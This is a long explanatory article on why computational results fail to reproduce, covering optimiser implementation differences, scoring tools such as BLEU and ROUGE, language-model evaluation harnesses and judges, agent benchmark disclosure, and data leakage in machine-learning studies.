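- reflect it back inside, giving 0.8;
- discard it and draw again;
- add a penalty to the result, so that the search learns to stay inside;
- transform the variables so that every proposal lands inside.

A description of the algorithm may not specify any of these methods, but the choice matters whenever good solutions lie near the edge. Biedrzycki ran the main Python program with two of them, a penalty and the program's default, a transformation. On the slope, the program needed less than a quarter as many evaluations with the penalty as with the default. On the last function, only the default reached the target, so neither method is always better.

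Versions with the same boundary method still differed significantly on six or seven of the 24 functions. The newer programs included later improvements to CMA-ES, along with different checks for numerical problems and different rules for deciding that a search had stalled. The stall rules matter because Biedrzycki restarted every stalled search from a new point until the evaluation budget ran out. Restarting too late wastes evaluations, and restarting too early may abandon a good search.

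According to The CMA Evolution Strategy's official download page, *CMA-ES Source Code*, all of its implementations follow a 2006 description of the algorithm very closely. That may well be true of the algorithm's core, but much of what Biedrzycki found was in the code around it.

General-purpose frameworks can differ even more. Ravber, Šmid and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Comparison of Single-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms Implemented in Different Frameworks*, compared six algorithms across 13 frameworks. They found significant differences in performance between implementations of the same algorithm at identical settings, sometimes even from the code of the algorithm's own inventors. Five frameworks could stop a run only after a set number of generations (rounds of the search), not after a set number of evaluations. This can make a comparison unfair, because a program that evaluates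 each candidate twice per generation gets twice the budget. Ravber and colleagues therefore added their own evaluation counter to every framework. They also had to leave out several versions of CMA-ES that crashed or never finished.

### Do the published settings explain the difference?

If implementations differed only in their default settings, authors could solve the problem by listing those settings. Ambrosini's *When the implementation matters more than the algorithm* (2026) tested whether this is the case for NSGA-II, a popular evolutionary algorithm for problems with several conflicting goals. NSGA-II keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines pairs of them (crossover) and makes random changes (mutation). The task was to choose 22 variables in the design of an office to achieve low energy use, little overheating and plenty of daylight. One implementation came from pymoo, a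 Python library, and three came from add-ons for architects' design software.

| Default | pymoo | Opossum | WallaceiX | SilverHawk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover index (lower spreads the offspring more widely) | 15 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Chance of mutating each variable | 1 in 22 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 22 |
| Values outside the limits | Clamped | Clamped | Not documented | Reflected |
| Duplicate solutions | Removed | Not documented | Not documented | Kept |

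Ambrosini gave each version of NSGA-II 5,000 evaluations and measured hypervolume, which grows as the solutions found cover more of the possible trade-offs. With a population of 100, pymoo's version beat those in the add-ons SilverHawk and WallaceiX by 5%. Three algorithms from standard Python libraries were within 0.7% of one another, so the choice of program mattered more than the choice of algorithm at that population size. With a population of 20, the three algorithms differed by 2.7%, but none of the gaps between versions of NSGA-II was significant. He ran the add-ons only five times per setting, so the test could easily have missed real gaps.

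Raising the population from 20 to 100 improved Opossum's result by 7.2% but worsened WallaceiX's by 3.3%, so the better setting depended on the version, although the change in WallaceiX's result could be due to chance.

He then copied the documented settings of each add-on into pymoo. With Opossum's low mutation rate, pymoo reproduced most of that add-on's response to population size, a gain of 5.1% compared with 7.2% in Opossum. The settings of SilverHawk and WallaceiX changed pymoo's result by at most 0.6%, while the add-ons themselves were 4.8% worse, so something else in their code must be responsible. A full list of settings is therefore worth publishing, but it can't replace the name and version of the program.

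Ambrosini develops SilverHawk, whose NSGA-II did poorly in the test, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate on this point. He also shows that a significant difference needn't matter to an architect. For typical targets on overheating and daylight, all four versions found designs within 2 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year of the lowest energy use that any program reached, a gap smaller than the building model's error of 2.84.

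### Scores for translations and summaries

Differences in scoring code have also affected results in language research. Translation researchers have long used BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a machine translation shares with a human one. The score depends on how the program splits the text into tokens. Suppose the human translation is "a well-known author." and the machine's is "a famous author." A program that splits only at spaces finds two of the machine's three tokens in the human version, "a" and "author." with its full stop. A program that separates punctuation finds three out of four, which raises the share of matching tokens from 67% to 75% for the same translation.

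Matt Post showed in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) that differences between common ways of preparing the text could change a score by as much as 1.8 points on BLEU's 100-point scale. Papers often claimed progress based on smaller gains. He released sacreBLEU, a program that takes ordinary text, splits it into tokens itself and prints its version and settings with the score. Two scores with the same version and settings are comparable if they come from the same test set.

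This solves the problem for researchers who use the program and publish the line. It can't correct older scores, which authors may still copy into their tables. SacreBLEU also has options of its own, so two papers that name only the program may have used different settings.

The history of ROUGE, a similar score for summaries, suggests that providing a standard program isn't enough. ROUGE had an official program from the start, but many researchers used other packages. In *Rogue Scores* (2023), Max Grusky reviewed more than two thousand papers that reported ROUGE. Most left out settings needed to reproduce the scores, and many used packages with errors that made the scores wrong. Because authors rarely name their scoring software, readers usually can't tell which scores are affected. Scoring language models' answers to benchmark questions has a similar problem and involves even more choices.

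Scoring two implementations of a method with the same code can't make them behave alike. Biedrzycki used the same scoring code for all his implementations of CMA-ES, as Bellogín and Said did for their recommenders, and the results still differed. Because the scoring was the same, they could attribute those differences to the implementations.

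## Why does one language model get different scores on one benchmark?

A benchmark for language models usually comes with fixed questions and correct answers, but it leaves open many details of how to put the questions to the model and mark its answers. The program that does this, called the evaluation harness, has to fill in those details. Two harnesses that fill them in differently can give the same model different scores.

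### One question through a harness

Suppose a question asks what plants take from the air to make sugar, and the options are A. Oxygen, B. Carbon dioxide, C. Nitrogen and D. Helium. The harness first puts the question into a prompt template, which determines, for example, whether "Question:" appears before it and whether the prompt lists the options. The harness may also add example questions with answers, often five, to show the model the format. For a chat model, it should also add the special markers that separate the user's words from the model's.

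The harness then needs an answer. It can compare the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, without letting the model write anything, or it can let the model write freely and search the text for an answer. With invented probabilities, five common methods could mark the same model like this:

| Method | What the harness finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the four letters | B has 0.30, A has 0.25 | Right |
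| Take the likeliest token of all | "The" has 0.35 | Wrong |
| Compare the full text of the options | "Oxygen" has 0.29, "Carbon dioxide" has 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 | Wrong |
| Compare the full text, adjusted for length | 0.29 against √0.27 = 0.52 | Right |
| Let the model write, then look for a letter | "The answer is carbon dioxide" | Wrong |

The third method works against long answers, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The fourth corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The fifth fails only because the model wrote the answer's text instead of the letter the harness looks for.

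### MMLU in 2023

The best-known case concerned MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. In 2023, Meta's model LLaMA-65B scored 48.8% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, but Meta's own paper had reported 63.4%. Hugging Face investigated the gap in a blog post, *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, by comparing three programs for running MMLU.

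MMLU's original code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM, a harness from Stanford University, took the most likely token from all possible tokens. The leaderboard used a harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, which compared the probabilities of the full answers. The prompts also differed slightly. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with EleutherAI's harness. Falcon-40B scored 55.8%, 57.1% and 52.7%, so it scored higher than LLaMA-65B on the leaderboard but lower with the other two programs. EleutherAI later changed its harness to follow the original code.

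EleutherAI's evaluation harness gives each task a version number, so authors can state which version produced a score. The group's 2024 paper, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, advises authors to publish their exact prompts and code, not to copy scores from other people's set-ups, and to release the model's outputs so that others can rescore them without rerunning the model.

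HELM mainly deals with gaps in coverage. Its developers found in 2022 that earlier work had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, and they raised that to 96% by running 30 models under the same conditions. OLMES, a 2024 standard from the Allen Institute for AI, standardises most of the choices in the table above, along with the prompt and the worked examples. It scores each model both by the answer's letter and by its full text, then keeps the higher score, because weaker models often can't cope with the letter format. Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024, logs every message and keeps the questions, the program around the model and the marking separate, so another team can replace one part without changing the others. However, OLMES and HELM scores still come from different tests.

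### Which gains in mathematical reasoning survived

In 2025 most developers of small reasoning models still chose their own evaluation settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues listed 21 models trained to solve mathematics problems. Across these models, developers had used seven named evaluation programs as well as custom code. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, and length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

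Besides rerunning nine models with new seeds, the team varied the settings. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's average score by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which restricts the model to its most likely tokens, moved it by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to improve scores but also made scores vary more. A low length limit cut models off mid-solution, and leaving out the chat markers lowered the scores of models trained to follow instructions.

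The evidence on hardware and harnesses is weaker than the paper suggests. Across five computer clusters, one model's average on the 30-question 2024 AIME varied by up to 8 points and another's by 6. With ten runs per cluster, chance alone would typically spread five such averages by about 4 points. Two models were also tested in two harnesses, LightEval and Evalchemy. One scored 26.6% in both, and the other scored 22.2% in LightEval and 17.7% in Evalchemy. The paper describes such differences as generally 1 to 2 points, which doesn't fit the 4.5-point difference in its table. But over three runs of 30 questions, that difference is only four answers out of 90, so this test can't show whether the harness mattered.

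The team then tested all the models it could in one harness, on one type of GPU, with settings tuned for each model. It used six mathematics tests, with ten runs on each of the three small ones and three runs on each of the others. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | How its developers trained it | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Starting point for the next four | 28.7 | 22.3 |
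| Open-RS2 | Reinforcement learning | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Starting point for Oat-Zero | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Starting point for OpenThinker | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| OpenThinker 7B | Worked solutions from a stronger model | 30.5 | 26.0 |

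The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but none of these gains held up. Of the models that started from the small DeepSeek model, Hochlehnert and colleagues count only DeepScaleR as a robust improvement. This is a little strict on STILL-3, because a plain t-test on its ten runs gives p ≈ 0.02 for the 6-point lead in 2024, although that result wouldn't survive a correction for the number of comparisons in the study.

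Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on the 2024 questions and 0.1 on the 2025 ones, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the older test. Reinforcement learning did produce solid gains on a 500-question test, raising the Qwen mathematics model from 64.3% to as much as 79.4%, but Qwen's own instruction-trained version scored 82.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues name one exception, Open Reasoner Zero. They say it beat the instruction-trained version on every benchmark, but their table shows it ahead on five of six.

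The paper's conclusion that models learn better from worked solutions than from reinforcement learning calls for more caution, because the two methods were applied to models with different prior training. DeepSeek had already trained its small model on a stronger model's solutions, so reinforcement learning had less left to add. OpenThinker started from a model that had not yet been trained on such solutions.

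### Agents bring more settings

An agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The program around the model, often called a scaffold, controls what the model sees, which tools it has and when it must stop. An agent that needs 60 steps to fix a bug will fail if the scaffold stops it after 50.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. One report used the official scaffold and the other a custom one, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime. After an afternoon of reading, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which score to cite.

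The score also depends on how many attempts the agent gets at each task. If an agent solves a task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A team with an automatic check that picks out the successful attempt could report 83% where another reports 30%, and it would use about five times as many tokens. Readers can tell these results apart only if the teams report how they combined the attempts, or at least what the test cost.

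Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore checked what twelve benchmark papers and their public code disclose. Eight of the papers concern agents, the subject named in the study's title, and the other four introduced older tests with fixed questions, such as MMLU. An auditor scored disclosure on each of five topics: 1 for full, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

| Topic | Agent benchmarks (8) | Older benchmarks (4) |
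|---|---|---|
| Version of the benchmark, subset and marking program | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, stopping rule and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings, number of attempts and date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each kind of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Average** | **0.38** | **0.66** |

The auditors found omissions but no false statements. No agent paper reported the tokens, money or time its runs used. None identified its software environment by a digest, a code computed from the environment's contents, so someone who follows the same instructions a year later may get different software.

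The scaffold topic, which the older benchmarks don't have, slightly raises the agent papers' average rather than lowering it, as stated in the audit. Without that topic, the average would be 0.36. The scores are also rough, because one person did all the scoring in a single pass and, for two papers, used only the abstract and the code's documentation. The scoring looks inconsistent too. The SWE-bench paper states its sampling method and number of attempts, which counts as full disclosure of model settings under the written rules, but it got 0.5 where another paper got 1. All twelve papers introduced a benchmark, so the audit can't show how well later papers describe their runs.

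### Models that change or disappear

A team that records every setting still can't repeat its test if the model is no longer available. Many models run only on their developer's servers, so the developer can withdraw them. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model that about a hundred papers had used. It then kept access open for researchers.

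A model can also change under the same name. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that providers silently redirect general names such as "gpt-4o" to newer versions, so two papers that tested "gpt-4o" six months apart may have tested different models. They ask authors to give the date of every run. The date lets a reader look for known changes to the model, but it doesn't restore access to the old version.

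Even openly announced model versions come out so quickly that measurements go out of date. *PaperScorer* (2026), a study of predicting which papers get accepted, measured almost no variation in GPT-5.4's results between runs. It then moved its main comparison to GPT-5.5 without repeating the measurement.

### Ten AI reviews of the same paper

Many benchmarks now use a language model as the judge because no simple program can grade an essay or a research report. Reviews of scientific papers are a good test of how consistent such judges are.

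The news story *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes an October 2026 University of Auckland study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues had AI models review 200 papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, ten times each under identical conditions. The study is almost certainly *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) cites for its work on variation between runs. The news story's headline is misleading, because 56.5% is the share of papers to which the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times, not the amount by which any score drifted.

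Ten identical scores is a demanding standard. If every paper had the same chance of getting its usual score on each run, a 94% chance would be enough for about 56% of papers to get ten identical scores (0.944¹⁰ ≈ 0.56). Two other OpenAI models gave ten identical scores for just over 30% of papers, which would correspond to a chance of about 89%. All ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. Voss regards even a one-point change between two readings as a basic failure in a reviewer, but human reviewers of the same paper often differ by more than that.

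Other studies also find that some judges are much more consistent than others. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), six models each reviewed ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of a model's ratings for a single paper was about 0.5 points for four models, 0.85 for GLM4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had two models judge 52 submissions from AI agents four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the submissions the same overall grade every time, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus was slightly more consistent on the individual criteria, but its changes of verdict were more often on criteria that decided the grade.

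A judge that gives consistent ratings may still judge badly. GPT-6 Astra was consistent partly because it failed every submission at the second of three stages. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), a system called Jev was one of the most consistent reviewers, changing its rating on a second review only 5% of the time. But it rated 99% of 150 papers "weak accept" or higher, while ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions.

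### A new version of the judge

Replacing a judge with a newer version can change the results far more than running it again. Guo had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, before the conference had decided on them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, recommended accepting 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers. Opus 5.5, released in September, recommended accepting 10% of the same papers. The share fell from 68% to 15% between two Gemini models on 60 papers. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison. When Guo reran these four models on up to 24 papers, only one to five verdicts changed.

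Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't bring their own acceptance rates close to that figure. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of the smaller set and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. The software used to run a model can also change its results. Guo ran the Claude models through Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line program. When he replaced its standard instructions with a single line, Opus 4.6's acceptance rate fell from 82% to 57%, but Opus 5.5 gave all 24 papers the same ratings as before.

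To find the source of the change, Guo removed the scores from the written reviews and had each version rate the other's text. Replacing an Opus 4.6 review with an Opus 5.5 review lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points on average, whichever version did the rating. Opus 5.5 lists a median of 27 faults per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6, and a third model judged that the paper's text supported more than four fifths of the faults from either version. So the difference isn't just that the newer version judges the same faults more harshly.

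The two versions agreed more on which papers were best than on what rating each paper deserved. Their rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73. When Guo counted each version's top 30% as acceptances, the versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when he used their ratings directly. Benchmarks that use a judge to compare systems should therefore be less affected by a change of judge version than those that report the share of answers above a fixed mark, provided the same version judges every system.

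### Reading a safety evaluation

Many safety evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. Most of the mistakes described here make a model look less capable than it is. A short token limit, missing chat markers or a scoring program that misses a correct answer can each lower the score of a model that is able to do the task. A low score is reassuring only if the testers used good tools and a generous budget and tried hard to get the model to succeed.

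The number of attempts matters especially for rare behaviour. If a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, a test with one attempt per request will usually show a refusal. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting the model to comply at least once.

If a language model classifies answers as harmful or harmless, the harmful share may fall from one report to the next because the judge model changed. Testers can check this by having each new judge mark a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. If its marks differ from the previous judge's, at least part of the change in the headline figure probably comes from the change of judge.

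## Can a result repeat exactly and still be wrong?

An exact rerun shows that a program still gives the published number, but not that the number supports the paper's conclusion. Gundersen and colleagues' review of why machine-learning studies fail to reproduce lists 41 design choices that can lead to false conclusions. One is choosing which data to include after seeing which choice gives a significant result, and anyone who reruns the final program will get that same result.

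### Are exact reruns worth the trouble?

By 2009, many machine-learning researchers wanted authors to submit their code and data with their papers. Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, objected that this would take a lot of work and prove little. He used "replicability" to mean an exact rerun, which he called "not worth having", and "reproducibility" to mean confirming a result with a different experiment. Today's ACM definitions use the two words the other way round.

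His example was the speed of light. In the 1670s, Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit. He concluded that light takes time to travel, but many astronomers preferred explanations involving Jupiter and its moons. More than fifty years later, James Bradley convinced most of the doubters with a different kind of evidence, small shifts in the apparent positions of stars. Repeating Rømer's observations would not have ruled out the other explanations.

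Drummond concluded that the more a second experiment differs from the first, the more support it provides. An exact rerun could at best show that the authors had done what they reported, and he didn't think fraud was common enough to justify the effort.

Drummond's critics mostly accept that reruns are weak evidence but still want them. *The Recomputation Manifesto* answers that rerunning an experiment should ideally take one click. Peng (2012), in *Reproducible Research*, more or less agrees with Drummond's objections to a later form of the proposal but draws the opposite conclusion, because shared code and data let other people challenge a finding. He adds that a fraudster can easily make faked results reproducible, so reruns may not even catch fraud, the one use Drummond allowed them.

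Reruns also help people who want to do something new. Language Log's *Replicability vs. reproducibility* quotes the software researcher Thilo Mende, who points out that a team applying a published method to new data can first check its own program against the published results. Sharing materials can also help people find mistakes faster. *Reproducible Pattern Recognition Research* (2016) discusses an influential economics paper that supporters of austerity cited around the world and that contained errors, including one in an Excel spreadsheet. Recalculating the spreadsheet would have given the same wrong answer every time, but releasing it at the start would probably have exposed the mistakes sooner.

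Reruns take little effort only if the authors have done the preparation, which was the work Drummond worried about. Collberg's assistants could build the programs for only about half of the papers they tested. Even so, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note in their essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that checking a paper's code and data takes far less time than repeating a study in psychology or medicine.

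Drummond's point about evidence has held up better than his advice. *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022) similarly argues that available code matters relatively little while researchers compare methods inconsistently. In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) distinguish reproducible methods, where the original code gives the same results, from reproducible findings, where a different experimental set-up leads to the same conclusion. They warn that making methods easier to reproduce can weaken the findings, because a conclusion drawn from one fixed seed may hold only for that seed. When they ranked image classifiers on handwritten digits using one run of each, the order changed greatly with the seed.

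### Predicting coin flips with 76% accuracy

Data leakage can produce a high score that repeats exactly but is meaningless. The scikit-learn documentation has an example made entirely of random numbers. They could stand for 10,000 medical measurements on each of 200 people, with a coin flip deciding who is labelled ill, so no program can be right more than about half the time on new people.

Suppose a researcher wants to keep only the 25 most useful measurements. It is a mistake to choose them using the labels of all 200 people and then split the people into 150 for training and 50 for testing. The program trained this way labels 76% of the test group correctly (38 of 50). If the researcher splits the people first and chooses the measurements using only the training group, the score is 50%.

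The wrong method appears to work so well because there are so many measurements. Across 200 people, the correlation between a random measurement and the labels has a standard deviation of about 1/√200, or 0.07. Among 10,000 measurements, about 25 will by chance have a correlation above 0.21 or below −0.21. The researcher picked exactly those measurements using data that included the test group, so the chance correlations tend to hold there too.

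The random seeds in the example are fixed, so every rerun gives 76%. A significance test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because someone guessing would get 38 or more right out of 50 less than once in 5,000 tries. A second team that wrote its own program but followed the same steps on the same data would also score well above 50%. To find the mistake, someone has to check which data each step used or test the program on new people.

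Software can prevent this error. In scikit-learn, a researcher can put the selection of measurements and the training into a "pipeline", which fits every step using only the training data. The pipeline can't prevent the error if the researcher selects the measurements before running it.

### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into eight types. The right-hand column below gives a rough judgement, which is not part of their scheme, of whether a program could find the problem.

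| Type | Example | Could software find it? |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test set | Scoring a model on its own training examples | Yes, from the code |
| Preparing all the data together | Filling in missing values before the split | Usually, from the code |
| Selecting features on all the data | The coin-flip example | Usually, from the code |
| Duplicates | The same scan in both sets | Exact copies, yes; altered copies, sometimes |
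| Illegitimate features | Using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure | No, it takes knowledge of the subject |
| Testing on the past | Training on 2020 and testing on 2018 | Yes, if the records have dates |
| Related examples | Tissue images from one patient in both sets | Yes, if the records identify patients |
| Biased choice of test set | Leaving out borderline cases of autism | No, it depends on what the paper claims |

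A tool that checks only the data will miss several of these types of leakage. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a page about such a tool, acknowledges that some types are errors in how researchers build the pipeline, not properties of the data.

Kapoor and Narayanan also count the affected papers. Their latest list, on Princeton University's website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, dates from May 2024. It includes 41 reviews from 30 fields, which found errors in 648 papers. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) still cites that figure. The 2023 article listed 294 papers in 17 fields, fewer than the 329 papers in the 2022 preprint. Stricter counting probably explains the drop, since the preprint included all 62 papers from one radiology review and the website includes only 16 of them.

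Twenty of the 41 reviews state how many papers they examined, and those 20 found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. One review in law accounts for 156 of the 560. The true rate in machine-learning research could well be lower, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. But most of the reviewers read the papers without looking at the code, so they will have missed some leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that 648 is a vast underestimate of the total.

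A paper on the list may still have a correct conclusion. DataEval's page says that the findings of the 329 papers in the preprint did not hold up after correction, but Kapoor and Narayanan counted papers with errors and did not reanalyse them all. It is also hard to measure how much leakage raises scores. Hossain (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, reports an average accuracy of 95.5% in studies with high leakage and 80.2% in studies without any. The studies may have differed in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

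### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in one field. Several political scientists had reported that complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared complete code and data. Four contained leakage, the same four that claimed an advantage for complex models. All four appeared in top-10 journals.

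The scores below come from the preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) and cover two of the four papers, by Muchlinski and colleagues and by Colaresi and Mahmood. Both papers compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with older regression models named after their inventors. The measure is AUC, the chance that a model rates a random case where war broke out as riskier than a random case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

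| Test | Model | Published | Rerun | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski | Muchlinski random forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Muchlinski | Hegre–Sambanis regression | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Muchlinski | Collier–Hoeffler regression | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Muchlinski | Fearon–Laitin regression | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Colaresi | Colaresi–Mahmood random forest | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Colaresi | Muchlinski random forest | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
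| Colaresi | Fearon–Laitin regression | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The rerun matched all three of Colaresi and Mahmood's scores to two decimal places, but their conclusion was still wrong. After correction, the best regression model beat the best random forest in both tests. In the third paper, correction reduced the complex models' lead from 0.14 to 0.01.

In Muchlinski and colleagues' test set, over 95% of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. They filled the gaps with a program that used the training data and each test case's actual outcome (war or peace). For a peaceful case, the program filled in numbers typical of peaceful cases in the training data, so these numbers revealed the outcome. The random forest gained most because it could learn the narrow ranges the numbers fell into, whereas the risk predicted by a logistic regression can only rise or fall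 steadily with each variable.

The corrected scores are rough, since a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor measure of any model. Kapoor and Narayanan don't defend its use, and they had to fill in the missing values with different software. But they showed that the published evidence for the complex models was invalid.

This case supports both Drummond and his critics. Rerunning the code seemed to confirm the false result, but reading it revealed the error, which nobody could have found from the papers alone, according to the preprint. Making code public doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its errors. Two published critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues' paper missed this one, and it was still there after Muchlinski's team revised the code in response.

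### Test questions in the training data

Language models are trained on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmark questions and their answers also appear. If a question was in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answer from that data instead of working it out. This problem, called contamination, resembles the duplicates in the table above, except that the people testing a model often can't inspect its training data.

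Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 200 of them were in the training data. If the model gets 95% of those right and 60% of the others, it scores 67%. Rerunning the test gives about the same score, although the model can solve only 60% of such questions when they are new.

Questions written after the developer collected the training data would reveal the difference, but testers would need many of them. With 200 new questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points, too large to establish a 7-point drop with confidence. The new questions may also be harder, so testers should compare the model with others on both sets. For example, Oat-Zero's lead over its starting model almost disappeared on the newer AIME, though contamination is only one possible reason.

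A developer can use software to search the training data for benchmark questions, but a simple search will miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can automate testing a model on new questions, but somebody has to write the questions first, and once published they may end up in the next model's training data.

### Code that does something else

A paper can also describe a sound experiment that its authors didn't run. Suppose the coin-flip researcher writes that the 25 measurements were chosen using only the training group, but the code chooses them using all 200 people. Readers will find nothing wrong with the paper. Anyone who runs the code will get 76%, but a team that writes its own program from the paper will get about 50%.

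*Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) suggests that such a team should work from the article first and turn to the original code if the results don't match, to find where the two programs differ. Looking at the code too early makes it easy to copy the mistake. This check catches only differences between the paper and the code. If the paper had described choosing from all 200 people, a faithful reimplementation would have repeated the error.

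Independent reimplementation is rare. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) calls it labour-intensive and finds very little research on it. Ordinary software can compare the outputs of two programs, but it can't check whether a program matches a written description. Language models can attempt that check, and AI agents can also write the reimplementation. A person still has to decide whether a mismatch matters, because many differences don't affect the conclusion.

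### Results that hold on one dataset

A sound experiment with correct code may still support a narrower claim than the one published. Kapoor and Narayanan cite models that detected pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital but did not work well on images from another, because the hospitals produced their images slightly differently. If the first hospital's test set was properly separated from the training data, the original score was correct for that hospital, but a claim about pneumonia patients in general would still be wrong.

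Bouthillier and colleagues looked for the same problem in their 2019 experiments, training ten well-known image classifiers on six datasets with ten seeds for each combination. They ran everything once with hyperparameters published for one family of classifiers and once with a separate search for each classifier and dataset. Either way, the rankings varied widely between datasets. Researchers who tested on only one dataset, even with many seeds, could have picked a best classifier that others outperformed on another dataset.

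They consider such a reversal useful. If a method wins on some datasets and loses on others, it may work better on small datasets or certain kinds of image, and finding out which would make the claim more precise.

Researchers can check a result by repeating the comparison on data from other sources. Software can do this easily when the datasets are in a common format, but it can't choose the datasets. The model would probably pass a test on another thousand X-rays from the same hospital, but that wouldn't show whether it works on X-rays from elsewhere.

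## What do experiment frameworks record and control?

To rerun an experiment, a team needs to know exactly what the original researchers ran, and often nobody wrote it down. Suppose the researcher who developed method A in the hypothetical paper gets her score of 91.2%. Her settings file gives a learning rate of 0.1, but she typed 0.01 on the command line. She had changed a line of the training program without saving the new version to the project's history. A colleague had just removed some blurred scans from the shared image folder, and she had cropped the remaining images with a script she later deleted. She used whatever version of PyTorch was on the machine and left most of its settings at their defaults. This was also the twentieth combination of settings she had tried.

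When she writes the paper two months later, she has forgotten about the script and copies the learning rate from the settings file, where it is still 0.1. It's an honest mistake, but a team that follows her paper will run a different experiment. Her readers also can't tell that 91.2% was the best of twenty scores.

People who try to use research code often run into problems. *ReproRepo* (2026) collected 7,553 reproducibility problems reported on GitHub for 1,149 of 12,686 machine-learning papers. A few heavily used repositories account for many of the reports, so some of the other papers may have no reports only because nobody tried their code.

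### What research repositories contain

Wolter, Veeramacheneni and Hoyt (2025), in *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, searched the repositories behind machine-learning papers for signs of good software practice. The figures below come from the first version of their survey, Wolter and Veeramacheneni's *Position* (2025). Their program extracted the GitHub links from each paper and looked for standard files and folders at the top level of each repository. For 2024 it found 1,008 repositories from the conference ICML, 898 from ICLR and 1,568 from NeurIPS. These are the results for ICML:

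| Practice | File or folder that counted | Share of repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction for users | README | 95% |
| Permission to reuse the code | LICENSE | About 50% |
| List of required libraries | requirements.txt or environment.yml | 39.2% |
| Code that others can install as a package | setup.py or pyproject.toml | About 25% |

If a project has no licence, GitHub's terms let other people view and copy it on the site but not use it in other ways. The missing lists of libraries are surprising because a single command can produce one. NeurIPS asks authors for such a list, but the repositories for its papers were no more likely to have one than those for papers at the other two conferences.

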